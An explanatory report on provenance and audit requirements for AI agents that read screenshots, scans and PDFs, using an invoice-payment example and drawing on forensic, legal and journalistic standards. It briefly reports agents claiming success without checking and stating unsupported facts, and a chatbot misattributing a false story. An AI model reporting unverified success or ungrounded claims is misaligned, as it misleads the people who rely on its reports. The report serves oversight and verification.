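# Provenance requirements for claims made by AI agents reading screenshots and documents

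## How AI agents turn screens and documents into claims

Provenance is the record of where something came from. For a statement produced by software, it covers which source the statement is based on, when and how the software captured that source, what read it, and who or what changed it along the way. These records matter more now that companies let AI systems read screens, scans and PDF files, report what they found, and act on it by paying a bill or filing a form. The person responsible for the payment usually did not see the screen. A provenance requirement specifies what the system must provide so that this person, or an auditor two years later, can check the statement independently.

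Computer-use agents are AI systems that operate a computer by looking at screenshots and issuing clicks, keystrokes and other actions. Suppose an accounts department gives an agent a scanned invoice for €4,180.00 and asks it to compare the invoice with the order on the supplier's web portal and, if it finds no problems, pay it through the bank's website. At the end, the agent reports that the amount is €4,180.00, the invoice matches the order, the supplier's bank details are unchanged, and the payment was sent.

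### The agent loop

The agent contains a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. The model cannot move a mouse, so a surrounding program does that. In the cycle described by OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use*, the program sends the task to the model, carries out the returned list of actions in order, and sends back a screenshot of the updated screen. This repeats until the model stops requesting actions. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents' answers rest on what appeared on their screens, describes a similar loop. At each step, its program also gives the model the user's request, a text description of the screen and the history of earlier actions.

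*Computer use tool*, Anthropic's documentation for connecting its Claude models to a desktop, defines a click as a pair of pixel coordinates counted from the top left corner of the screenshot. The model can also type, scroll, wait or zoom. Screenshots often reach the model at reduced size, which makes small print, such as an account number in the invoice's footer, illegible until the model zooms in on that region at full resolution. The model can request several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and then a screenshot, but it then sees only the screen at the end of the sequence.

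When the model has no more actions to take, it returns ordinary text as the agent's report. Nothing in the basic loop links the report's sentences to the earlier screenshots, so the model can write "the payment was sent" even if no confirmation page appeared. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes acts as if its actions had succeeded without checking the results, and suggests instructing it to take and evaluate a screenshot after each step. OpenAI also advises developers to check the saved result before reporting success.

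### Three channels for reading

An agent can read the same screen through pixels, through recognised text, or through the page's underlying structure.

When an agent works from pixels, the vision-language model interprets the screenshot directly. This works for anything a screen can display, but a screenshot leaves out a lot of information. *Tactile* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026), which describes a software layer that helps agents operate desktop programs, gives the example of a screenshot showing the word "Send". The image usually does not show whether the word belongs to a working button or what should change after a click. The model can also go from image to finished sentence in one step, which leaves no intermediate transcript for someone checking the agent's work to inspect.

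Optical character recognition (OCR) converts the text in an image into a transcript of machine-readable characters. In *Tactile*, each recognised line also comes with its position on the screen, so a checker can compare it with the image. However, OCR does not identify the role of the text. An invoice may print a subtotal, a tax amount and a total, and the characters "4,180.00" alone do not show which one they are.

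Page structure is the machine-readable description behind a screen. For a web page, it is either the tree of elements from which the browser draws the page (the DOM) or the accessibility tree, a version made for the screen readers that blind people use. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) explains that the accessibility tree drops decorative markup and keeps each element's type, label and state. *TimeWarp* (2026) prints one wiki page in all these forms. Where the screenshot shows the word "RecentChanges" in a row of other words, the accessibility tree lists a clickable link with that name. An agent reading page structure gets the characters exactly as the page supplied them, with no risk of misreading a blurred digit.

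Most current agents use either raw screenshots or a text version of the accessibility tree, according to *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents* (2026). Combining the two is also common. *OS-Omni* (2026), a set of test tasks for agents, supports screenshots, the tree, or both, although its main test uses only screenshots. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* recommends using the tree where a page has a usable one, and screenshots for whatever the tree does not describe, such as graphics the page draws itself, remote desktops, and some content embedded in a frame from another site.

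Some sources do not offer all three channels. A scanned PDF can consist only of images, as *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025) points out. For the scanned invoice, the agent therefore has only pixels and whatever text OCR can recover from them. The supplier's portal is a web page, so it also has a structure.

### When the channels disagree

The structure may lack text descriptions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, examined AndroidControl, a 2024 collection of recorded phone tasks that developers use to train and test agents. About 43% of the elements that needed a text description had none. Among input controls such as text fields and checkboxes, the share was 73%, or 69% if the hint text inside a field counts as a description. Some of the unlabelled images are probably decorative, so the overall gap may be somewhat smaller than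 43%. Still, an agent that relied on structure alone would often be unable to tell what a field is for.

A tree can also be out of date. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of agents for blind computer users, cautions that a web page's structure may not reflect the complete or current state of the interface. The portal could show the order as "amended" on screen while the tree the agent read a moment earlier still had the old status.

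In a PDF, the page that a person sees and the text that a program extracts come from separate processes, and the PDF standard does not require the two to agree (Liu and Ming, 2026, *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*).

Ordinary file conversion also causes disagreement, even when the document is sound and nobody is trying to deceive. In *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) gave a model 76 real policy documents and asked it to list the requirements the author had marked with red text or highlighting. They scored the answers from 0 to 1, rewarding marked requirements and penalising others. The score was 0.690 when the conversion preserved the formatting, 0.150 with docling, a mainstream converter that discards colour, and 0.075 with plain text. With docling, the model also named unmarked requirements about four times as often. Nothing in the converted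 text showed that formatting was missing, so the model guessed. If a supplier printed a new account number in red to draw attention to the change, the same kind of conversion would remove that warning.

A claim about what a document contains is incomplete until the record names the channel that produced it. Liu and colleagues' software attaches a source label to every item it offers the agent. Channels can also be used to check one another. Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026) use page structure, OCR and accessibility data this way in *Hallucination as Exploit*, and note that the benefit depends on the channels failing independently. That is hard to achieve with a scan, because OCR and the vision-language model both work from the same pixels, and a smudge that turns an 8 into a 3 may mislead both.

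### Claims and the kinds of support behind them

A claim is one statement by the agent that can be true or false on its own. "The invoice is fine" bundles several claims, which a checker has to separate before testing any of them. Claims deserve this attention because, as Zhang and colleagues observe, an agent turns observations into claims before it turns claims into actions. Unlike a wrong photo caption, which is just a bad answer, a wrong field from an invoice can set off a payment.

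The provenance of a claim has to show what supports it, not just what led to it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of research on recording agents' work, separate evidence that supports a conclusion from events that merely influenced it. Suppose the agent's stored notes from last month contain the line "supplier's account verified", which may well lead the agent to report that the bank details are unchanged. If the note was wrong, it influenced the claim without supporting it. A complete log of the run would show that influence but not whether the note supports the claim. Wang and colleagues also rank a citation that the agent writes for itself as the weakest kind of link, since an agent can cite a passage that it did not use or that does not support the claim.

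*TROVE* (2025), which sets models the task of tracing sentences to their sources, distinguishes three ways a source can support a sentence. In quotation, the sentence copies all or part of its source. In compression, it paraphrases or summarises the source. In inference, it follows logically from one or more sources but appears in none of them. *TROVE* also has a category for other relationships, including contradiction. *GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops this category as rare and vague, and trains a model to label each sentence it writes with a source document, a source sentence and one of the three kinds of support. Dropping it would be a problem for the invoice, because if the portal shows an order for €4,810.00, the most useful thing an agent can record is that the order contradicts the invoice.

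How much work it takes to check a claim depends on its kind of support. For a quotation, the checker only has to look at one place in the source. For a compression, the checker has to read everything it condenses, and for an inference, the checker has to verify the premises and then the step from premises to conclusion. Wei and colleagues tested 14 language models and found them good at quotation but much weaker at inference.

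The agent's four claims look like this:

| Claim | Kind of support | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| The amount is €4,180.00 | Quotation | The total line on the scanned invoice |
| The invoice matches the order | Inference from two sources | The invoice and the order page, plus a rule for what counts as a match |
| The bank details are unchanged | Inference | The invoice and an older record of the supplier's details |
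| The payment was sent | Claim of completion | Evidence from the bank, captured after the agent acted |

None of the four claims in the table is a compression, as "The invoice covers three months of maintenance" would be if it condensed a dozen lines. Unlike a text file, a scan has no characters to copy, so even the simplest claim, "€4,180.00", is a person's or program's reading of an image. The invoice alone cannot establish that the bank details are unchanged, because that requires comparing them with earlier details that the invoice does not contain.

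A true claim can still lack provenance. Nam and colleagues describe an agent that recommended Google's data analytics course on Coursera, an online course website, as suitable for beginners. The agent had stayed on the landing page, without searching for relevant programmes or opening their pages. The description may well be accurate, but the model already had it from training, and nothing on the screen supported it. The strongest agent in the test did this kind of thing in about one run in eight. The same thing could happen with the invoice. If the supplier has billed €4,180.00 every month for a year, an agent could report the right total without opening the file, but it would report the same total in the month when the price went up, and be wrong.

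### What a checker has to ask

Someone who wants to rely on the agent's report needs to check several things separately, because the report can fail any one check and pass the others.

1. Was the screen captured? If nobody stored an image of the order page, the match between invoice and order is beyond checking once the supplier edits the order.
2. Is the source genuine? An agent can capture a forged invoice perfectly and read every digit of it correctly.
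3. Was it read correctly? A genuine invoice for €4,130.00 can come out of a poor scan as €4,180.00.
4. Where is the evidence? "See the attached PDF" sends the checker through every page, while a marked rectangle around the total settles the matter in seconds.
5. Does the evidence support the claim? The two totals may agree although the supplier delivered fewer items than the department ordered.
6. May the agent act? Some claims decide whether a payment should go ahead at all, and for those a company may want stronger evidence, or a person's approval.

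After the agent acts, the first five questions apply again to the claim that the payment was sent, with the bank's website as the source.

Other professions faced these problems long before AI agents existed. Forensic examiners have to show a court that a piece of evidence is the one collected at the scene, so they keep a chain of custody, a record of who held it, when, and what they did to it. Journalists often receive pictures and documents from strangers and have developed routines for checking them before publication. Archivists look after records that people must be able to trust even when the office that created them no longer exists. The standards in these professions came out of disputes over real evidence, so they are a better starting point than rules written from scratch.

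They need some adjustment, because an agent differs from a human witness. A lawyer can ask a witness how she knows something, and her answer draws on her memory of being there. An agent asked why it reported €4,180.00 generates new text. Wang and colleagues treat such explanations as model-generated text that does not by itself establish how the model reached its output. But every screen an agent sees passes through a program as an image file, and the program can keep an exact copy, which nobody can do for what a person saw.

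## Capturing what the agent saw

An exact copy of a screen helps a checker only if the company can later show where the copy came from and that nobody has altered it. Digital forensics, the examination of computers and data for investigations and trials, has the most developed rules for this. Those rules are mainly for people who collect evidence after a crime or dispute, so some need adapting for a program that captures screens all day.

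### What forensic standards require

ISO's *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012), better known as ISO/IEC 27037, divides the work into four activities. Identification means searching for potential evidence, recognising it and documenting it. Collection means gathering the physical items that hold it, such as a laptop. Acquisition means copying a defined set of data, and preservation means safeguarding its integrity or original condition. An agent doesn't gather physical items, so collection mostly doesn't apply. For the invoice, identification means working out that the scan, the order page and the supplier's earlier bank details all matter. The program around the model then has to copy all three and keep the copies intact.

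ISO defines a digital evidence copy as the data together with a means of verifying it, so an image file alone does not qualify. The usual means is a hash, a short fingerprint that is computed from a file and changes if any part of the file changes. ISO defines spoliation as making or allowing a change that reduces the value of evidence. A company could do this unintentionally by letting its software shrink old screenshots to save disk space until the small print became illegible.

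The ISO standard covers only data that is already digital, not the conversion of analogue material. The invoice began as paper, so the capture is evidence of the PDF that reached the agent but not of what happened at the scanner. If the scanning could matter, someone has to keep the paper.

Williams (2012), in *ACPO Good Practice Guide for Digital Evidence*, gives four principles for police in England, Wales and Northern Ireland (ACPO was the Association of Chief Police Officers):

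1. Police and those working for them should not change data that a court may later rely on.
2. Anyone who has to access original data must be competent to do so, and able to explain in evidence what they did and what its implications were.
3. Investigators should keep a record of every process they apply to the evidence, so that an independent third party can examine those processes and get the same result.
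4. The person in charge of the investigation is responsible for making sure that everyone follows the law and these principles.

An agent can break the first principle simply by opening an order on a portal, which may switch the order's status from "new" to "viewed", and a stray click can make a more serious change. The program should therefore capture each page before the agent clicks anything on it, and the company should give the agent a read-only account if one is available. The second and fourth principles require a person, because an agent cannot give evidence or take responsibility. Someone in the company has to be in charge, and someone has to understand the capture software well enough to explain it.

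Horsman asked in 2020, in *ACPO principles for digital evidence*, whether the police principles remain wholly valid after so much change in technology and forensic practice. According to the police's own listing, the ACPO (2012) guide is dated, but a national standards board reviewed it in March 2021 and found it current and relevant. Forensic work on crime in England and Wales must now also meet the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities statutory code of practice version 2*, which came into force in October 2025.

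The closest match to an agent's work is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) released in an advance version in 2020 for investigators who gather evidence online. For a web page that may be used in court, OHCHR's minimum is the address, the HTML source code, and a capture of the full page showing the date and time. Best practice is to also save embedded images and videos, their metadata, surrounding context such as comments, a hash, and details of the collection, including who collected the page, when, from which network address and under what identity. Investigators should also keep material as close to its original format as possible and document any conversion.

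OHCHR accepts that a plain screenshot may be enough for internal working material. By the same reasoning, a company could use a lighter procedure for an agent that summarises news pages than for one that pays invoices, since a supplier may contest a payment.

### Screenshots in court

In US federal courts, the party offering an item has to authenticate it under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence. *Authenticating Digital Evidence* (Grimm, Capra and Joseph, 2017) explains that this means producing enough admissible evidence to support a finding that the item is what the party claims it is. The evidence needed therefore depends largely on the claim. With good records, a party can fairly easily support a claim that a screenshot shows what the portal displayed to its account at 09:14 on 3 November, but a claim that the supplier agreed to the price shown needs much more than the screenshot.

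Rule 901(b) gives examples of evidence sufficient to authenticate an item, including testimony from a witness with knowledge, circumstantial evidence, and a description of a process or system showing that it produces an accurate result. The last suits an agent because often nobody was watching the screen. The rule makers' note, reprinted in Justia's *Rule 902*, gives X-rays as a familiar example. A witness can explain how the machine works even though nobody saw the broken bone.

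Since December 2017, two additions to Rule 902 have allowed a written certification to replace that witness. Rule 902(13), reproduced in Judicature's *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money*, covers records generated by an electronic process or system that produces an accurate result. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file, if a process of digital identification, usually a hash comparison, authenticates the copy. Under both rules, a qualified person must sign the certification, and the other side must receive notice so that it can object.

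Joseph's *Self Authentication of Electronic Evidence* states that a certification under Rule 902(13) has to set out the signer's qualifications, the testimony the signer would give at trial, and the process that generated the evidence. A bare statement that the system is reliable is not enough. A company could use Rule 902(13) for the screenshot its program took and Rule 902(14) for the copy it gives the court. The company will struggle to find a signer if nobody there can describe the capture program. A certification of the screenshot also does not cover the model's reading of it, which is a separate process with its own errors.

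In 2009, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion of screenshots from the Internet Archive, a public library of saved web pages, because they had not been authenticated. In *United States v. Gasperini* (2018), prosecutors used such screenshots to show the jury websites registered to the defendant for use in a scheme involving fake clicks on advertisements. The court upheld their admission because the archive's office manager had testified about how the archive captures and preserves pages, as Justia's *Federal Appeals Court Finds that the Internet Archive May be Used as Evidence* recounts.

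In 2014, the Second Circuit threw out a conviction over a printed profile page from a Russian social network. eDiscovery Law's *Second Circuit Vacates Conviction for Failure to Authenticate Printed Profile* quotes the court's reason, which was that prosecutors had not shown that the page was the defendant's own profile rather than one he did not create or control. The printout may have been a perfect copy, but prosecutors still had to link the page to him.

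The third case shows how much a party can lose by keeping only pictures. In *Edwards, Jr. v. Junior State of America Foundation* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, 2021), a student alleged that another student had sent him racist and homophobic Facebook messages. His father had given their youth organisation partial screenshots. The organisation asked for full screenshots or the exact date and time, and received neither. During the lawsuit, it asked for the messages in Facebook's own file format, whose metadata could have confirmed or refuted them. By then the student who made the allegation had permanently deleted his account. A computer forensics expert stated that online tools make it very easy to fake a Facebook conversation, but that fabricating one on the platform itself would be very difficult. The plaintiffs did not contest this.

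eDiscovery Today's *Failure to Authenticate Facebook Messages Results in Sanctions* (2021) reports that the judge let the lawsuit continue but barred the plaintiffs from offering any evidence of the alleged messages. This was a penalty for failing to disclose and preserve evidence, not a ruling under Rule 901, but the practical lesson for an agent is much the same. An image without the data behind it may be worthless once someone disputes it and the original is gone.

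### What goes into the capture record

A capture record is the stored image or file that the agent worked from, together with the details someone needs to check it. The program around the model should write the record, because the model can get details such as the time and address wrong, while the program can read them directly from the clock and the browser.

*Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (Solozobov, 2026) describes the container fallacy, the mistaken assumption that having a record means being able to answer an auditor's question. A company can avoid it by first identifying the questions an auditor is likely to ask, then storing what is needed to answer them.

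The program should store both the original image and the one the model received, because the model often receives a reduced version. A checker needs the smaller image to see what the model could have read, and the original to tell whether a digit was blurry on the screen or became blurry when the program shrank the screenshot. Suppose the screen measures 2560 × 1600 pixels and the model receives 1280 × 800. A digit 12 pixels tall is now 6 pixels tall, so an account number that is clear in the original may have been illegible to the model.

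The record also needs the scale and position of each image, so that a checker can find the same spot in both:

original position = top left corner of the crop + scale × position in the model's image

Here, scale means the number of original pixels per pixel in the model's image. If the total appears at (906, 520) in the half-size image, it is at (1812, 1040) in the original. If the model then receives a full-size crop whose top-left corner is at (1600, 900), the same total appears at (212, 140). Without the scale and the crop's corner, a checker could look at the wrong part of the page.

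Without a reliable capture time, nobody can tell whether the agent saw the order before or after the supplier edited it. OHCHR recommends synchronising the computer's clock with a time server. The image and the page structure need separate times, because the program captures them one after the other and the page may change in between.

The record should hold the page's full address, including any part that identifies the order. Without it, a checker may not be able to find the page again. The record should also name the account the agent used, because what the portal shows depends on who is logged in.

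The agent should record the window size, zoom and scroll position with each screenshot. Many sites rearrange themselves to fit the window, and a narrow window may hide a column, such as the one that lists delivered quantities. Without these settings, a checker who finds something missing from a screenshot cannot tell whether it was also missing from the page.

OHCHR points out that a page's HTML source contains much more than the visible page and helps to authenticate it. Without the page's structure, a reader may not be able to tell whether the word "Approved" in a screenshot is an order's status or part of a picture. Many pages use scripts to fetch their contents after loading, so the source sent by the server may not include what the agent saw. The program should also store the element tree or accessibility tree as it stood when the agent read the page.

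OHCHR tells investigators who monitor websites with automated tools to record each tool's name and version. An agent's record should likewise include the name and version of the capture program and browser. Otherwise, a company that later discovers a bug in one version cannot tell which captures it affected, and whoever signs a court certification may describe the wrong software.

**The hash and trusted timestamp.** The program should compute a hash of each file as soon as it captures the file, before anything can alter it. Without a hash, the company can only assert that the file is unchanged. If a dispute is likely, the program can also send the hash to a timestamp authority, an outside service that adds the current time and returns both, digitally signed. Without this timestamp, the only evidence of the time is the company's own clock, which the company could have changed. The authority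 receives only the hash, so it learns nothing about the invoice.

For the invoice and the order page, the record might look like this:

| Item | Scanned invoice | Order page |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Two-page PDF attached to the supplier's email of 2 November 2026 | Order 7731 on the supplier's portal |
| Time of capture | 3 November 2026, 09:12:40 UTC | 3 November 2026, 09:14:07 UTC |
| Address | Email message number and attachment name | Full page address, ending in the order number |
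| Account | Accounts department mailbox | Agent's read-only buyer account |
| Original | The PDF exactly as received | Screenshot, 2560 × 1600 pixels; full-page capture, 2560 × 5200 pixels |
| Image the model received | Page 1 at 150 dots per inch, 1240 × 1754 pixels | Whole screenshot at half size, 1280 × 800 pixels |
| View | Page 1 of 2; page 2 not opened | Zoom 100%; top of page, no scrolling |
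| Page structure | None, because the PDF contains only images | HTML source and accessibility tree, 09:14:08 UTC |
| Software | Capture program 3.2 and its PDF reader | Capture program 3.2 and browser version |
| Hash (SHA-256, shortened) | 7c1e…90ab | b45d…2f17 for the screenshot, and one for each other file |
| Trusted timestamp | 09:12:42 UTC | 09:14:10 UTC |

Even before looking at the images, a checker can see that the agent never opened the second page of the invoice and never scrolled down the order page. Either unseen part could contain something that affects the payment, such as a credit note or a later amendment.

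### What a hash proves

A program checks a stored screenshot by recomputing its hash and comparing the result with the recorded one. If they match, the file has not changed since it was first hashed. The record has to name the hash method because some older methods are no longer safe. ISO's 2012 text mentions MD5 and SHA-1 as common choices, but researchers had already produced different files with the same MD5 hash by then, and others did the same for SHA-1 in 2017. SHA-256 is now the usual choice, and OHCHR advises investigators to follow the currently accepted standard.

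A matching hash shows only that the image has not changed since the program computed the hash, so it cannot be used to detect earlier edits. It also does not show that the page was true, that the capture was complete, or that the portal showed anyone else the same thing. A screenshot of a forged invoice has a valid hash, and so does a picture of only the top third of a page.

Vela and Pellicer (2026), in *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, add that a hash can reveal a change without showing who made it. They also warn that an administrator may be able to tamper with the register of hashes. If the company keeps the hash beside the screenshot, anyone who can replace the screenshot can probably replace the hash too.

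A trusted timestamp helps with this, because the company cannot rewrite the timestamp authority's signature. It proves that the file existed by 09:14:10, but the file could be much older. Someone could submit a screenshot from May in November and get a valid November timestamp. Establishing the time of capture therefore still depends partly on the company's clock and its account of how the program works.

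The company also has to keep a chain of custody for the file after capture. OHCHR's definition includes transfers, analysis and disposal, with dates and times. For an agent, most of the entries will concern programs: the capture program saved the file, the storage system received it, and an OCR program read it. An employee may then have opened it during a review. The aim is the one Williams gives for the police, to show that the evidence is "no more and no less" than when they first took possession of it.

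OHCHR recommends keeping an untouched evidentiary copy and doing all analysis on separate working copies. This is especially useful when files are verified by hash, because re-saving an image in another format changes its hash even if the picture looks identical. A reviewer who brightens a faint scan should do so on a working copy and note the change.

### Pages that change or differ between users

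The third police principle, that an independent person should be able to get the same result, is hard to satisfy for websites. Police can copy a suspect's hard disk and let someone else examine the copy. Williams acknowledges that copying may be impossible for data on a remote system, where a competent person may have to access the original directly. An agent on the supplier's portal is in that position. An auditor who visits the page two years later may find a different order status or no page at all.

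An auditor can therefore repeat only part of the work. They can check the hash, read the stored image, and run the same or another model on it, but they can't repeat the original visit. The capture record is the only evidence of that visit, so the agent's program should capture the order page when the agent first opens it, and again just before payment if any time has passed. OHCHR similarly advises investigators to collect content that is likely to disappear even while they are still verifying it.

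To tell whether the order changed between those two captures, the program has to compare the relevant fields, such as the total, the status and the supplier's bank details. Comparing hashes will not show this, because a clock on the page, a rotating banner or a new session number can change the hash even if the order is the same.

Two people can also see different versions of a page at the same moment. A portal may show prices negotiated for one customer, translate the page, or hide an internal note from buyers. A careful claim from the agent would be "the portal showed our buyer account a total of €4,180.00 at 09:14 UTC". If it matters whether others see the same total, a colleague can open the page from another account or network and capture it again.

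Sometimes another party holds a better record. Williams gives the example of contact between two mobile phones, where the phone companies' call data is likely to be more complete than the handsets' logs and has more reliable dates and times. Similarly, a supplier's signed order confirmation may be better evidence than any screenshot of the portal. For public pages, the *Gasperini* decision suggests that a copy from an independent archive can be valuable if someone can explain how the archive works, but such an archive normally cannot reach an order page behind a login.

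### Evidence below the visible part of the screen

A screenshot shows only what fits in the window. The order page in the example is 5,200 pixels tall and the window shows 1,600 pixels of it, so the agent saw less than a third of the page. Whether this is a problem depends on the claim. The line with the total is enough to support "The order total is €4,180.00", but supporting "The order has no amendments" takes the whole page, because an amendment could be anywhere on it.

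The program can add a full-page capture by having the browser draw the whole page as one tall image, or by scrolling down and joining several screenshots. Some pages load more items only when the user scrolls, so the program should scroll to the bottom once before capturing. A table with its own scroll bar may hide most of its rows even in a full-page image, so the program should capture it separately. Joined screenshots may repeat a fixed menu or cover a line of text at the seams, so the program should label them as joined.

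The full-page capture must not replace the screenshots that the model received. Suppose an amendment raising the price appears at the bottom of the page. A checker with only the full-page capture might conclude that the agent read the amendment and ignored it. The model's half-size screenshot proves that the agent did not see it, but the checker still needs the full-page capture to know that the amendment existed.

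Capturing whole pages also collects more than the task needs. A full-page capture of the bank's website could include salaries and payments to other suppliers. OHCHR tells investigators to assess material before collecting it, partly to avoid gathering too much and partly to protect privacy. An agent's program cannot always predict which page will matter, but it can limit full-page captures to the pages the task requires, such as the order and the payment confirmation, and leave out the bank's account overview.

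## Testing whether the source can be believed

A citation to an invoice shows that an account number appears there, but not that the supplier put it there. An agent may read a forged invoice correctly and cite the exact line. A checker who follows the citation will find the number, and the company will still pay the wrong account.

Chatbots make similar mistakes with news. In a July 2026 test, Meta AI was asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the magazine never published such a story. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

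An AI can misreport a credible source. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) split Google's AI search summaries into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages cited for it. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims, and whether a claim was supported was largely unrelated to how credible the pages were.

### How journalists check a source

Urbani (2019), in *Verifying Online Information*, a guide for the journalism training organisation First Draft, divides verification into five checks. First Draft uses the same five for photos, videos, articles and social media accounts, and they also work fairly well for an invoice. The guide uses "provenance" more narrowly than the rest of the field does, to mean only whether the checker has the original.

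| Check | Journalist's question | Question about the invoice | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Is this the original? | Is this the file the supplier issued, or a later copy? | The agent can fetch the original email and look for the same invoice on the portal |
| Source | Who created it? | Did the supplier's own staff send it? | The agent can check the sender's address; a person may need to ask the supplier |
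| Date | When did they create it? | Do the dates of the invoice, file and email fit together? | The agent |
| Location | Where did it come from? | Is the bank account in a country where the supplier does business? | The agent, since an international account number begins with a country code |
| Motivation | Why did they create it? | Who gains if the company pays? | A person |

First Draft calls provenance the most important of the five checks. The date on a copied file may be the date of copying, and the person who posted a picture may not have taken it. For the invoice, the best starting point is the email exactly as the mail server received it. Many mail systems add a digital signature for the sender's domain (the part of the address after the @ sign), which the agent's program can verify. A colleague's screenshot of the email doesn't contain that signature.

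First Draft also warns that someone can research a website's owner and an article's date at length without testing the article's central claim, which should be tested first. For an invoice, the first check is whether the department ordered the work and the supplier did it. The agent can find the order, but the person who let the maintenance crew into the building is a better source on whether the crew came.

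In an excerpt published by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, the European Journalism Centre's *Verification Handbook* tells reporters to assume that material from the public is inaccurate, or that someone has cut it up or reposted it in a different context. They should then find the original, establish where and when it came from, and "triangulate and challenge the source". They should also learn as much as possible about the person who uploaded it before asking whether that person created it, so that they have something to compare the answer with.

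An accounts department can't investigate every invoice this way, and most of its invoices are genuine. It can have the agent run the quick checks on all of them and pass on the ones that fail, along with any that give new payment details. Much of the work is repetitive and suits software, such as comparing an invoice with the last thirty from the same supplier. But someone at the company has to judge whether a supplier's explanation is plausible, and has to answer for that judgement if it is wrong.

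Journalists, like the investigators the Berkeley Protocol advises, save posts before they finish checking them. Bellingcat, an investigative group that works largely from public photos and videos, offers a free program that archives online posts in bulk. An agent's capture program already saves the pages the agent opens. The company should also save anything it consults later to test the source, such as the supplier's contact page.

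### What counts as independent confirmation

Two sources confirm a claim independently only if an error or lie in one would not automatically appear in the other. Ten websites that copied the same false report count as one source. So a reporter who finds a story in several places traces each version back to where it began.

The invoice and the email it came with are not independent, since the same sender wrote both. The company's own supplier records are a better source, but only if their contents came from somewhere else. Suppose an employee copied a new account number from last week's email into the accounting software. The invoice and the software would then match, but that wouldn't show the number was correct. The agent needs to see when someone last edited the record and what source they used.

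Having a second model read the same scan can catch reading errors, but it does not confirm that the source is correct. If the number in the document is false, both models will report it.

### AI-made documents

FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, warned banks in November 2024 that it was receiving more reports of suspected AI-generated media, especially fake identity documents. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reported on a 2026 test of whether chatbots would produce false news graphics in the style of real outlets. The testers could use ChatGPT to imitate the German outlets Tagesschau, Bild and CORRECTIV, but not the BBC or the *New York Times*. Only one provider put a visible label under the image. A screenshot with a familiar layout is therefore weak evidence that the outlet published what it shows.

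In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) tested publicly available image models, including Stable Diffusion, Flux and Nano-Banana, and found that they imitated the look of identity documents but not the structural details that forensic examiners check. He concludes that people may be overestimating the risk that such forgeries will pass a forensic examination.

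This is less comforting for invoices, because an ordinary invoice is text and a logo on a white page, without the security features that a forger can get wrong on a passport. Image models have also improved since January 2026. Researchers are now studying business documents directly. *Beyond Natural Images* (2026) introduces AIGDoc, a collection for studying how to detect AI-generated document images, and *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026) examines the people who approve loans. The loan study cites a 2026 paper by Ren which, according to its title, found that the image model GPT-Image-2 cannot recognise its own faked documents.

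A detector can still be useful for flagging invoices that someone should investigate. But the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that an invoice is real, because the detector may miss forgeries made with a newer model or an ordinary word processor.

### Signing a file's history

Instead of looking for signs of forgery, a checker can look for positive evidence of where a file came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes an open standard for this. Its public name is Content Credentials, and it works as follows:

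1. A camera or editing program writes statements about the file, such as which device took the picture, when, what edits followed, or that an AI model generated it.
2. The program computes a hash of the file's content and adds it to the statements, which ties them to that particular file.
3. It lists the hashes of all the statements and signs the list with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold. A certificate from an outside authority identifies the signer. The program can also add a trusted timestamp.
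4. It packs the statements, list and signature into a manifest, which it usually stores inside the file.
5. If someone crops the picture in another program that supports the standard, that program signs a new manifest and keeps the earlier one as part of the history.
6. The checker's software recomputes the hashes, verifies the signature, and looks up whether the certificate comes from an authority on its trusted list.

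A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed these statements and that nobody has changed the protected content since, but it does not show that the statements are true. A camera could also correctly sign a photograph of a forged invoice. Missing Content Credentials are not evidence of forgery, because most genuine files have none. The most useful result for an accounts department may be a signed statement that an AI model produced the image, since a supplier would have to explain that.

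A screenshot of a signed image normally loses this provenance data, because the screenshot program copies only the colours on the display into a new file and leaves the manifest in the old one. Copying the manifest across would not help, because the hash inside it would not match the screenshot. Some publishers also embed an invisible watermark or register a fingerprint of the picture, so that software can find the manifest in an online store. This can work from a screenshot, but only if the publisher set it up beforehand.

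An agent that works only from screenshots cannot check Content Credentials, even when the image on its screen has them. The program around it has to download the original file, run the validation and add the result to the capture record. The model shouldn't judge the signature by a badge on the page, because anyone can add a badge to a page.

### Signed PDFs and structured invoices

PDF files have had digital signatures for much longer. The sender's software computes a hash of the document, signs it and stores the signature in the file. Later software can append changes without overwriting the signed part, so a PDF reader can often show which version the sender signed and whether anyone added something afterwards. Under EU law, an organisation can use a "qualified electronic seal", a signature that meets certain security requirements. Courts must then presume that the document is intact and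 comes from the organisation named in the seal, unless someone shows otherwise.

The checker still has to read the name on the certificate, because a green tick beside an unknown company's signature does not show that the usual supplier sent the invoice. A printed and scanned copy of a signed PDF loses the digital signature, for the same reason that a screenshot loses Content Credentials.

A signature establishes where a page came from, but the agent still has to read the page. A structured electronic invoice removes most of that work. The European standard EN 16931 defines a separate field for each item, including the total with tax, the amount due and the supplier's account number. Because the invoice is a data file, an ordinary program can take €4,180.00 from the "amount due" field without a vision-language model, and it doesn't have to decipher blurred digits or guess which of several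 numbers is the total.

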